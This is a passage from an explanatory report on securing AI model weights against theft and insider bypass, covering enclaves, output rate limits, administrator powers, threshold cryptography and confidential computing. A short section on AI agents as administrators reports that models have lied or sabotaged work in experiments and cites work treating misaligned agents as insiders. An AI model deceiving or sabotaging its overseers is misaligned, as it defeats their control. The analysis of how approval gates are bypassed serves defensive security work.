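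Storing the weights in fewer locations helps less if many people can still open the files. RAND therefore wanted even authorised users to reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Most users never need to read the weights. A customer only needs to send text and get text back, and a researcher who is fine-tuning a model can often work through a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed. For work that needs complete freedom, RAND suggested a room of computers cut off from every network, where nobody may bring in or take out an electronic storage device.

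### Enclaves that run only signed code

Thiergart and colleagues take these ideas furthest. They propose a network that may link several offices and data centres but has no connection to any outside network. Smaller, separately isolated areas within it, which they call Weight Enclaves, hold a developer's most capable models and every system that needs direct access to the weights. A researcher elsewhere on the network can send a model a question and receive an answer, but can't open the weight files.

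The chips in an enclave run only programs that carry a valid cryptographic signature, a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Staff write and test each program outside the enclave, and then someone with the key signs it. Nobody may type commands into a live coding session inside the enclave. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves take place outside the enclave, on confined machines with looser rules about code.

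This would change research work a good deal. According to RAND, many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings, give users full access to the weights. Teams would have to replace or restrict those tools, and wait for a signature before trying an idea.

Signing each program is not enough. As RAND pointed out, repeated requests to a seemingly harmless program that returns one weight at a time can extract all the weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe a related problem, in which operations that are individually safe release protected data when run in a particular order. They report that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this, and suggest that the chips' built-in software could enforce an approved order.

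Signing also gives considerable power to whoever holds the key. If one engineer can approve and sign code alone, that engineer can get through the enclave alone, however many people the quorum requires for using the model. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and RAND warns specifically about features that let someone force a change through without that approval.

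### Limiting how fast data can leave

The enclave's last defence is a physical limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if an attacker defeats the software undetected. The limit relies on the weights being large enough to take a long time to send. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it over a 10 gigabit-per-second link, a common speed in a data centre, takes about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

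| What someone tries to send | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 400 KB per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model, 1 TB | 13 minutes | 93 days | 285 years |
| Half-size version, 500 GB | 7 minutes | 46 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of the half-size version, 125 GB | 2 minutes | 12 days | 36 years |

A thief may not need the whole file. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves both the file and the time needed to steal it, and RAND noted that such versions still perform decently. It added that a quarter of the weights might give someone dangerous capabilities if the model has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which different parts of the network handle different inputs. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory. On that assumption, stealing the one-terabyte model would take nine days instead of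 93. The developer would have to lower the limit to 100 kilobits per second to make it take 93 days again.

Even 93 days may be too short to notice a theft. Google took about a year and a half to learn of Linwei Ding's uploads, long enough to send the full terabyte almost six times at one megabit per second. The developer therefore has to set the limit according to how long a theft might go unnoticed and how long the model will remain worth stealing. Alarms still help, because they may let the developer stop a slow transfer before it finishes.

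The table's limit of 400 kilobytes per hour, or about 890 bits per second, is RAND's example for researchers who run arbitrary code on the weights. RAND estimated that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, so a researcher who only wants to read results should rarely notice the limit.

RAND also suggested giving each approved researcher a monthly allowance of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, or eight years to remove a tenth of it. But 50 researchers using their full allowances would remove 600 gigabytes a year. That is 60% of the model, far above the 1% a year that RAND gave elsewhere as an example of a safe total. An attacker who took over all 50 accounts could do the same without persuading any of the researchers to help. A limit on each person therefore needs to be paired with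 a limit on everyone's combined output, set below the sum of the individual allowances.

All of this assumes that the model is much larger than the answers that have to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say so, and add that developers will need other controls where the assumption is false. It could easily be false for a popular commercial service. Suppose, for illustration, that customers together receive 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, at about four bytes each. The service would then legitimately send out a terabyte of text every 29 days. A limit high enough to serve those customers would also let someone send out a terabyte of weights in about a month.

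The draft is mainly for a developer that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, and so could send out much less data. It suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, combining results, or sending out only a plan for an experiment that weaker models then carry out. RAND warned that limiting the rate of output might stop working if models with dangerous capabilities could fit in much smaller files.

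The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others expected them to be ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled the matter, since their draft leaves the thresholds open.

A limit on the network connection also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. But it means that a theft one person might have managed remotely now requires getting past guards and the second person in the room.

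### The cost to training across several sites

A slow connection is a serious obstacle to training one model at several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to stay in sync. Each exchange can be roughly as large as the model, depending on the method. At one megabit per second, a single one-terabyte exchange would take 93 days.

Thiergart and colleagues require each enclave to fit within one facility and forbid direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the limit on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under these rules, and offer one speculative alternative, in which sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would swap updates once a day by courier. Each delivery would add another copy to the inventory, and anyone who handled it might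 misuse it. In the draft, they ask for better ideas.

A developer could avoid the conflict by protecting only the finished model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that run models without training them. Hardware called data diodes lets information through in only one direction, and the software stays fixed. RAND believes developers could build these centres now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. It recommends them only for national security, emergency response and trials, because their limited connections and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for most other work. Such a centre would protect the copy inside it, but the developer would still have to account for the checkpoints and research variants held where it trained the model.

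Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against the most capable states. Nevo expected a full-scale site to cost tens of billions of dollars and thought one was unlikely without government support. The group behind the SL5 draft hopes developers can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Until then, a developer that wants to train at the largest scale and also serve the public will have to accept weaker protection for at least some of its copies.

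### Why a copy can't be recalled

An unprotected copy of a model's weights works without the developer, so the developer can't cut off access to it the way it could by changing a stolen password. The holder can duplicate the copy, remove its safeguards by further training or give it to someone else. Even if the developer finds the holder and gets the files deleted, it has no reliable way to confirm that no other copy remains.

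Using the copy is also very cheap compared with creating the model. RAND quoted an estimate of $78 million to train GPT-4, and less than half a cent for a model to produce a thousand tokens. A thief still faces some costs, including suitable hardware, and the copy won't improve when the developer releases a better model. RAND concluded that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public.

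An approval rule for copying therefore has to take effect before the transfer. Approvers who are unsure about a use of the model can allow a small trial first, but they cannot send the weights to a partner on a trial basis.

### When the same capability is available elsewhere

Someone who can't copy a model may still be able to obtain much of what it can do through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Limits on outgoing data are less effective against distillation because the answers take up far less space than the model. Suppose the training set contains a billion tokens of answers, or about four gigabytes. At one megabit per second, sending those answers out would take nine hours, while sending the one-terabyte model would take 93 days. Under the stricter limit of 400 kilobytes per hour, the answers alone would take more than a year.

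The approvers might authorise all of those answers. A million ordinary questions can look like normal use, especially if the person spreads them over many accounts. To catch this, RAND recommended adding up activity across each user's sessions and across all users at a given time. But most of the experts it consulted were very uncertain about how feasible such attacks are, so nobody can say with confidence how much ability would pass to the new model. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model's outputs as assets to protect in their own right, partly because of this risk.

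A person could also take the developer's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that these are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's memories as well as on servers. An important idea may be short enough to pass on in a conversation or read from a colleague's screen, and limits on network connections would not stop that. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it, but this makes collaboration harder.

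Stolen methods are slower to exploit than stolen weights, since the thief still needs data, chips and skilled staff to train a model. But they could greatly reduce the computing power the thief needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million in computing to train today would cost about $12.5 million in two years and $1.6 million in four, even if chips did not improve.

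The same trend helps people who steal nothing. A rival may publish a model with similar abilities as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the strongest closed ones by some months. Developers often release them without the checks that would show how dangerous they are. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation standards they used, and most met none. An approval board may therefore not know whether the capability it is guarding is already available for free.

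*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how controls on a dangerous capability are affected when the capability costs less to reproduce. As the cost falls, more people have a reason to acquire the capability, so a control can weaken even if nobody changes or breaks it. Sytsma concludes that measures which raise the cost delay this, and that governments should use the time to protect whatever else a person needs to cause harm with the capability, such as the materials or laboratory equipment for a weapon.

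A free, equivalent model largely defeats an approval rule meant to stop anyone from getting help with a weapon. It matters less if the rule is meant to stop one person from commanding millions of AI systems, as in the scenario that Forethought described, because other people can download the model too and the person would still need enough chips to run millions of copies. A rule that also required approval for large allocations of the developer's own computing power would probably remain useful after rival models had caught up.

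## What can administrators do without approval?

An approval system is software that somebody has to install, fix and restore after crashes. The people who do this work need powers that approvers don't vote on. Even if a developer tracked down every unsanctioned copy of a model, dozens of administrators might still be able to bypass the approval system and reach the official copy. Each administrator's powers depend on which part of the system they run.

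### The layers beneath an approval screen

An approver usually sees a short request, a reason and a button. The approval process depends on at least six underlying layers, each with its own administrators. The table shows roughly what a single administrator at each layer could do alone on ordinary equipment if the developer has taken no special precautions. Companies divide this work differently, so the entries are a starting point for questions about a particular system.

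| Layer | Who usually runs it | Run the model? | Copy it? | Change the rule or its logs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval software | The developer's engineers | Yes | Only if the same gate controls copying | Yes |
| Identity accounts | IT staff, often with an outside login service | Yes, by posing as approvers | Yes, by posing as someone with access | Yes, by posing as an administrator |
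| Key storage | Security engineers | If the keys also authorise programs | Can unlock an encrypted copy, but needs the files too | If the keys also protect the logs |
| Operating system and cluster software | Infrastructure engineers | Yes | Yes | Logs on the same machines |
| Cloud provider | The provider's engineers | Depends on the hardware | Depends on the hardware | The provider's own access records |
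| Building | Guards, technicians and repair contractors | Rarely | If they can remove unencrypted storage | Door records and camera footage |

Approval software recognises accounts but can't tell who is using them. Someone in the IT department who can reset passwords and issue new security keys may therefore be able to produce three approvals alone, and the log will name three people who took no part. Google's door records had the same weakness, since they registered Linwei Ding's badge when a colleague scanned it. The login service's records would contain evidence of the bypass, and an approver might complain that an old key had stopped working. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping approvers' accounts out of the ordinary help-desk process and handing over replacement keys only in person.

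The engineers who run the operating system and the cluster software that assigns jobs to chips have the broadest powers. They can usually start a job that never contacts the approval software, and the only record of it may be on machines they control. Repairing a failed cluster at night requires much of this access, so developers find it hard to take away.

Control over one layer of a system generally brings control over whatever runs on top of it, but not normally over the layers below. For example, an engineer who controls the operating system can replace the approval program that runs on it.

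### Who approves changes to the approval system?

Administrators can be made to ask for approval too, for example by requiring three of five people to agree before an engineer changes the approval software. Another program then has to enforce that rule, and another engineer maintains that program. The questions that Saltzer and Schroeder asked about O'Hara apply to that engineer as well, and they recur for as long as each safeguard is another piece of software with an owner.

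In practice, the chain has to stop at something no single person can change, such as a key split among several people. If two people together can replace that key, they can get around a rule that three of five people must approve use of the model.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives an unusually specific account of how the company controls access to model weights. An employee who needs access must present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic had announced in October 2024 that it planned to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights", according to its online policy history (Anthropic, 2026).

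Anthropic applied a similar idea to the code behind its security systems. It began requiring extra reviews for some changes and a cryptographic signature on every change. But it also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do. Every large organisation has such exceptions, and Anthropic deserves some credit for mentioning them. However, it did not say how many there were or whether any gave access to the weights. An outsider would need to know both to work out how many people could act alone.

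### Where the usual safeguards fail

Dual authorisation is strongest when it doesn't depend on a program that counts approvals. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it with "split knowledge", in which each person holds part of a secret and nobody can act without combining the parts. An administrator then gains much less by editing the list of approvers, because the edit doesn't supply the missing part. The weak point becomes the machine where people combine the parts, since whoever controls it may be able to keep the whole secret.

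Separation of duties means splitting jobs that would be dangerous together between different people, such as writing a change and approving it, or running the model and keeping its logs. It tends to weaken because people keep their old permissions when they change jobs, and a small team on a night shift may hold every role between them. It also fails if all the roles rely on one login service, because an administrator of that service can pose as anyone in those roles.

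Temporary access shortens the time in which an administrator's account can be misused. If 20 administrators have permanent access to the weights, they have a combined 175,200 hours of access a year. If each of them instead requests a four-hour window twice a month, the total falls to 1,920 hours, or about 1%. This helps a lot against an outsider who steals an administrator's password at a random moment. It helps much less against a corrupt administrator, who can wait for the next window. Four hours is ample time to copy a large model over a fast connection.

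Keeping the logs with another team or company makes them harder to alter later. An administrator can still stop a machine from sending its records, although the sudden gap would alert anyone watching for it. The more common failure is probably that nobody reads the logs. The record of an authorised engineer opening the weights also doesn't show whether the engineer's stated reason was true.

Emergency access is a deliberate exception to these controls. Under US government guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their SL5 draft, organisations should weigh the danger of requiring dual authorisation where public safety needs an immediate response. Organisations usually keep a sealed credential that alerts several people when anyone uses it and expires within hours. Someone who doesn't report to the person who used it reviews what happened, typically the next day.

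A next-day review works well for actions that the developer can undo, but it is nearly useless for copying a model's weights, because by then the copy may be anywhere. A developer could reasonably create an emergency credential that lets one person stop a model or cut its network connection, but not export weights or change the list of approvers. The review should also cover what caused the emergency, because an administrator may be able to cause the outage that justifies using the credential.

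All of these safeguards rely on people to approve requests, and people who do that all day tend to stop reading them. Suppose an approver receives 40 requests each working day, or about 10,000 a year, and one of them is improper. Spending five minutes on each would take more than three hours a day, although approving them unread would almost always be the right decision. If two approvers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting the improper request, it gets past both a quarter of the time. If the second simply trusts the first, it gets through half the time, as if there were only one approver. A developer can reduce the number of requests by giving staff tools that don't expose the weights, and can occasionally submit a deliberately improper request to see whether anyone objects.

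Dual authorisation fails if the two people collude, even when both read every request. Collusion is probably more likely among administrators than among approvers, because the two people who understand a system well enough to check each other usually work in the same team under the same manager. Choosing the second person from another department makes collusion harder, but that person may not understand the request well enough to know whether to refuse it.

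### The NSA after Snowden

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, tried several of these safeguards at once. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors, had similar access in parts of the network (The Washington Times, 2013).

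Alexander announced a two-man rule, under which an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. Server rooms would be locked, and entry would require two people. The NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix. Schneier pointed out in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that the idea was old, citing the case of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold encryption secrets. Alexander also planned to eliminate about 90% of the administrators, mainly through automation, according to ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators*.

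The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examines seven of the 40 measures that the agency had adopted, chosen because they bore on privileged access. The agency had fully carried out two, sorting administrators into tiers with different powers and counting them. It had partly carried out two more, the two-person rule for data centres and a second login step for administrators. It had not effectively carried out the other three, which were monitoring what privileged users did, reducing their number, and reducing the number of people allowed to move data on removable media.

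The auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked at three of the four sites they visited. A two-person rule at the door does less good if anyone with a reason to be inside can get at the machines.

Before the reforms, the agency did not know how many people had privileged access. It had tracked them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which it could no longer produce. It removed some users' access, made them reapply, and reported a reduction. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the number of privileged users then rose steadily. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had cut the number of system administrators. Both may be true, since "privileged users" is a wider group, but the declassified version of the Inspector General's report omits the figures needed to check.

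The agency had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 measures were complete, but the auditors concluded that some of the measures it reported as complete were only partly so. The agency replied that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that nothing could entirely remove the risk from insiders, including contractors. The auditors accepted both points but thought the agency should have had a plan for measuring progress.

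The audit suggests how hard it is to know whether a two-person rule is in force, though it doesn't show whether the rule ever stopped a theft. An AI developer has far fewer sites than the NSA and may find this easier to check, but it lacks the NSA's powers to investigate its staff. Anyone checking an approval scheme could sensibly start by asking for a dated list of everyone with privileged access, along with last year's list.

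### Five tiers of staff

Thiergart and colleagues try to copy part of the government's system of security clearances. They sort every job at a developer into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to the most capable models and critical systems. These levels apply to people, unlike RAND's SL1 to SL5, which rate how well model weights are protected. Monitoring increases with each person's level, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits to close observation of what custodians do on sensitive systems.

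| Level | Vetting | Main obligations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Detailed background form, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | The same form | The same |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form plus interviews with the person and their referees | Accept dual authorisation; give notice of travel |
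| SenL-5, custodians of weights | Form and interviews, repeated every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Some of these obligations depend on the honesty of the person they are meant to check. A rule like the one for SenL-3 would have covered Ding's ties to Chinese companies, but he would have had to report them himself.

At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in any dual authorisation that involves the weights. Only custodians may enter the hardware rooms without an escort, and even they may not be there alone. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and outside repair technicians, needs a custodian with them throughout, and someone must log what they do.

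This prevents most of what one guard or technician could do alone. But a custodian watching a specialist replace part of a server may not know the task well enough to spot something wrong, and the US Air Force's rule requires that knowledge. The draft also requires only two people in the room. If two custodians can reach usable weights there, they can bypass a developer's 3-of-5 quorum, and the developer would have to add encryption or a third custodian to prevent it.

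Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop the most capable states. An employer can ask for disclosures and ring referees, but it can't search intelligence files. They suggest that developers may need classified government contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers, and they list this first among the draft's major open questions. They are also unsure how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. Until someone answers these questions, it seems safer to assume that vetting makes each administrator less likely to be corrupt, but by an unknown amount, and to rely more on limiting what any one of them can do.

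### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

The administrators who are hardest to count work for another company. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI models.

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic's policy at the time committed it to strong protection against corporate espionage teams, among other attackers. Habryka said a senior executive at a host company could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines and have the access records adjusted. He concluded that a competent team could then probably extract the weights, and that Anthropic was therefore breaking its own policy.

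Habryka thought this unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. Habryka complained that a published promise should match what a company can actually do, but did not call Anthropic's choice reckless.

Most of the argument depended on what "insider" meant. Anthropic's policy distinguished "basic" insiders, who had no access to systems that process model weights, from "sophisticated" ones, who had such access or could request it temporarily. In May 2025 the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to stop. It did so because, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main danger at that level of capability was large numbers of people getting help with weapons, and the few employees who might be able to steal a model added little to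 that danger.

Two people at Anthropic replied to Habryka. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, said the company extended the same protections to every cloud it used and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky said the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, wherever they worked, and later said he meant authorised access to the weights. He was unsure why the policy referred to systems instead, and promised to press for clearer wording.

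Habryka answered that neither reading of "insider" worked. If everyone who can access the machines is an insider, the exclusion covers perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, though readers had assumed 50 to 100. If only people with permission to access the weights are insiders, most data-centre managers are not, and the promise to stop corporate spies applies to them after all.

The text of the policy supports Habryka's position. Anthropic attached its definition of insiders as a footnote to the words "internal employees", and its 2025 account of its protections treats attacks on cloud providers separately, as a supplier problem. But Anthropic did require cloud providers to have protections equivalent to its own, including safeguards against their own insiders, approval for access and audit logs. Another participant in the exchange noted that Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged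 staff cannot read customers' data. Habryka doubted that this would hold against someone free to take the hardware apart.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July no longer lists the attackers that its security must stop. The company commits to protections at least as good as its existing ones. Its strongest language on insiders is in recommendations for the whole industry, which apply once AI can automate AI research. Developers should then be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably mean restricting employees and contractors, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. It does not specify whether a host's staff count as insiders.

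Williams and Freund observed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the rewrite kept existing protections in place but changed RAND's SL4 from an expected future commitment to a recommendation. They also thought outsiders would still depend largely on the company's own reporting. On this question, outsiders now have less to check than in 2025, because a promise to defend against specified attackers is easier to test than a promise to maintain current protections.

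Someone designing an approval rule can avoid the argument over definitions by counting everyone who can run the model, copy it or change the logs, whoever employs them. The host would have to supply part of that count. Without it, the developer doesn't know how many people its quorum really requires.

### AI agents as administrators

Developers increasingly give administrative work to AI agents, and an agent with an administrator's credentials can do whatever the administrator can. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat such agents as insiders. Most US government programmes against insider threats define an insider as a person, so an agent may escape the vetting and monitoring that a human in the same job would face. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models which lied or sabotaged work in experiments may not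 do so in ordinary use. They recommend testing each agent in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would hold even if it evaded both.

Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It already uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. If one copy of a model proposes a change and another copy approves it, the second probably shares any flaw in the first, so its approval adds little assurance. Anyone who can give instructions to an agent with administrator powers may also be able to use those powers, even if nobody decided to make that person an administrator.

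## Can encryption and secure hardware keep administrators out?

Encryption can remove many of an administrator's powers, especially if several people each hold part of the key, but it can't remove all of them. A model's weights must be decrypted before it can run, and from then on their safety depends on the machine that holds them.

### Splitting a key between several people

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet, but five must not. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Even a 3-of-5 quorum would need ten locks and six keys per person. Shamir's method gives each person a single number instead.

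For a 2-of-3 quorum, the method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret key is 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 4, which gives the line y = 7 + 4x. Approvers A, B and C receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19 respectively.

If A and C combine their numbers, they can see that the line rises by 8 over two steps, so its slope is 4. Going back one step from A's point gives the key, 11 − 4 = 7. A alone knows only that the line passes through 11 at x = 1, and a line through that point could start from any key.

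With ordinary numbers, A could still guess that some keys are more likely than others, for example by assuming that the slope is small. Shamir's scheme prevents this by doing the arithmetic on a clock with a prime number of hours. On a 13-hour clock, the three shares become 11, 2 and 6. For each of the 13 possible keys, exactly one slope would give A the number 11, so A learns nothing about the key. A real 256-bit key needs a prime about 78 digits long.

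The general k-of-n version replaces the line with a curve,

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

where a₀ is the key, the other coefficients are random, and person i receives q(i). Any k points determine the curve, and k − 1 points reveal nothing about a₀. Each share is about as large as the secret, so splitting a one-terabyte model five ways would produce five terabytes of shares. A developer would normally encrypt the weights and split only the key.

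An administrator can't lower the threshold from three to one by changing a setting. But the threshold is a number of shares, and one person can hold several. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, so that the president could sign cheques alone while ordinary executives had to sign in groups of three. Anyone checking a quorum therefore needs to know who holds each share.

When an approver leaves, the developer can issue new shares of the same key, which won't combine with the old ones. But three former approvers who kept their old shares could still use them together to decrypt the weights. To prevent this, the developer has to re-encrypt the weights under a new key and delete every copy that the old key opens.

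### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir imagined a cheque-signing device that accepts any three executives' cards, briefly rebuilds the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Threshold signatures avoid the risk that such a device keeps the key because, as *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* from the US standards agency NIST explains, the key stays split even while the signers calculate the signature.

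The line shows roughly how this works. The key, 7, equals 1.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 19, a weighted sum of A's and C's shares. Suppose signing a document means multiplying the key by 2. A calculates 2 × 1.5 × 11 = 33, and C calculates 2 × (−0.5) × 19 = −19. The results add up to 14, which is twice the key, and neither signer has seen the other's share. Anyone could halve 14 to find the key, so in a real scheme each signer also adds a random number to hide the key.

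*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a practical version. The signers commit to their random numbers in one round of messages and send their partial signatures in the next. Existing software can check the combined signature as if one person had signed. The scheme is secure only while fewer than the threshold number of signers are corrupt. The specification doesn't require a particular way of creating the key, but it describes one that uses a trusted dealer. The dealer sees the whole key and could keep it, so a developer would do better to have the approvers generate the key jointly.

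NIST has not yet standardised threshold schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites cryptographers to submit designs, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks about them for September and October 2026. New designs are desirable partly because NIST plans to disallow its current quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035, including the type that FROST produces in its most widely compatible versions.

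A threshold signature prevents an administrator from forging three approvals by editing the approval software. If the approvers keep their shares on their own devices, it also prevents forgery by resetting passwords. But a signature works only where something checks it, so an administrator who already has readable weights can run them on a machine that doesn't check for signatures.

### Why splitting the key isn't enough

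The chips running a model compute each answer by multiplying and adding the actual values of its weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that the weights must be fully decrypted for this. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet practical at the scale of a large model.

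Once three of the five approvers have released the key to an ordinary server, its administrators can usually copy the model's weights from memory without any share of the key. The model could therefore be stolen on its first day of use even if the approvers guard the key perfectly.

The usual remedy is confidential computing, hardware protection meant to keep data private during processing, even from the machine's administrator. The processor sets aside an area of memory that the operating system can't read, and switches off the debugging tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program. It can also produce an attestation, cryptographic evidence of which software it is running. Adapted to a quorum, the procedure that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe would work like this:

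1. Engineers write a small program that loads the weights and runs the model. Reviewers check it, and the quorum signs its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. When an operator starts the program, the hardware measures it by calculating its fingerprint, along with those of the software beneath it.
3. The hardware signs a report of the measurements. The report contains a one-time challenge from the server that guards the weights' key, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It also contains a new public key, whose private half never leaves protected memory.
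4. The key server checks that the report comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is one the quorum signed. It then encrypts the weights' key so that only the program in protected memory can open it.
5. The program decrypts the weights there. If a separate AI chip does the calculations, the main processor encrypts the weights again before sending them across, and the AI chip decrypts them in a protected region of its own memory, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes.

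If an administrator alters the program, its fingerprint changes and the key server does not send the key. The administrator can still switch the machine off, but should no longer be able to read the weights.

This procedure controls decryption, not use. Once the program has started successfully, it will answer anyone who can reach it. To enforce approval of each use, engineers have to build a check into the approved program that refuses any request without a valid threshold signature. An administrator couldn't remove that check without changing the program's fingerprint.

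### Who controls the key server?

Encryption doesn't keep administrators out if they can edit the key server's policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model. They compare three places to put the server.

| Where the key server runs | Who might release the key without the quorum | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cloud provider's key service | The developer's cloud administrators, or the provider | The developer has to trust the provider |
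| A server that the developer builds | That server's administrators | Hard to build securely |
| Protected memory | Whoever can approve new code for it | Hard to store the key through a restart |

The cloud service is the most convenient, but one administrator could bypass a 5-of-5 quorum by editing the policy. RAND's conditions for its two highest security levels effectively require the key to stay in protected memory. They also call for protection against physical attack, and for code that reviewers have audited and signed in advance.

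A developer could also do without a central key server. Each approver's device would hold one share of the weights' key, check the hardware's report itself and send its share only if the fingerprint matched. The program would combine three shares in protected memory. The developer would no longer have to trust the key server's administrators, but three approvers would have to respond every time a machine restarted. On a cluster where chips fail every day, the developer would soon want the devices to respond automatically, and would then have to trust whoever maintained them.

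Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to decrypt an especially dangerous model. They also recommend logging every decryption. If someone compares that log with the record of approved starts, a decryption that matches no approved start would be good evidence that there is a way to start the model without approval.

### The people and companies that remain

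Secure hardware reduces the number of people a developer has to trust, but some remain, and the chip maker is the hardest to remove. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each of its Blackwell AI chips during manufacture, and every report from the chip relies on that key. NVIDIA also runs the service that compares the reports with its list of known-good measurements. Someone who secretly altered the chip's design or built-in software could make the reports misleading, and a developer would have few ways to detect this.

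The people who write and review the approved program must also be trusted. The program has to be able to decrypt the weights, so a hidden flaw could let it leak them. Reviewers also need to know that the program on the machine matches the source code they read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties independently turn the same source code into a program and check that the results are identical. Otherwise, one compromised build machine could add code that no reviewer sees.

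A short program is easier to review, as Anderson argued about the reference monitor. Anthropic has said it is exploring a small "model loader and invoker" that does little except decrypt data, pass it to the AI chip and return encrypted results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think such a program might serve many models and rarely need to change. Reviewers would still have to check the operating system and third-party libraries it relies on.

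As with signed code in an enclave, whoever can approve a new version of the program has the most direct power, since the new version could export the weights. Changes to the list therefore need at least as many approvals as copying the model does.

The developer also has to withdraw approval from every flawed version. Suppose reviewers find a serious flaw in version 3 and the quorum approves version 4. If version 3 stays on the approved list, an administrator can start it on a genuine machine, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The developer could sensibly let one person withdraw approval, since the worst result is probably an interruption to the service.

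Secure hardware could greatly reduce the risk from administrators. In the earlier example, twenty administrators with a 1% chance each of being corruptible created a risk of about 18%. If secure hardware left only three engineers able to approve a new version, each able to do so alone, the risk would be about 3%. If two of the three had to agree, it would be about 0.03%, less than the 0.12% risk from the 3-of-5 quorum itself. These figures leave out flaws in the chips and dishonesty at the chip maker, neither of which can be estimated well.

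### What current chips can do

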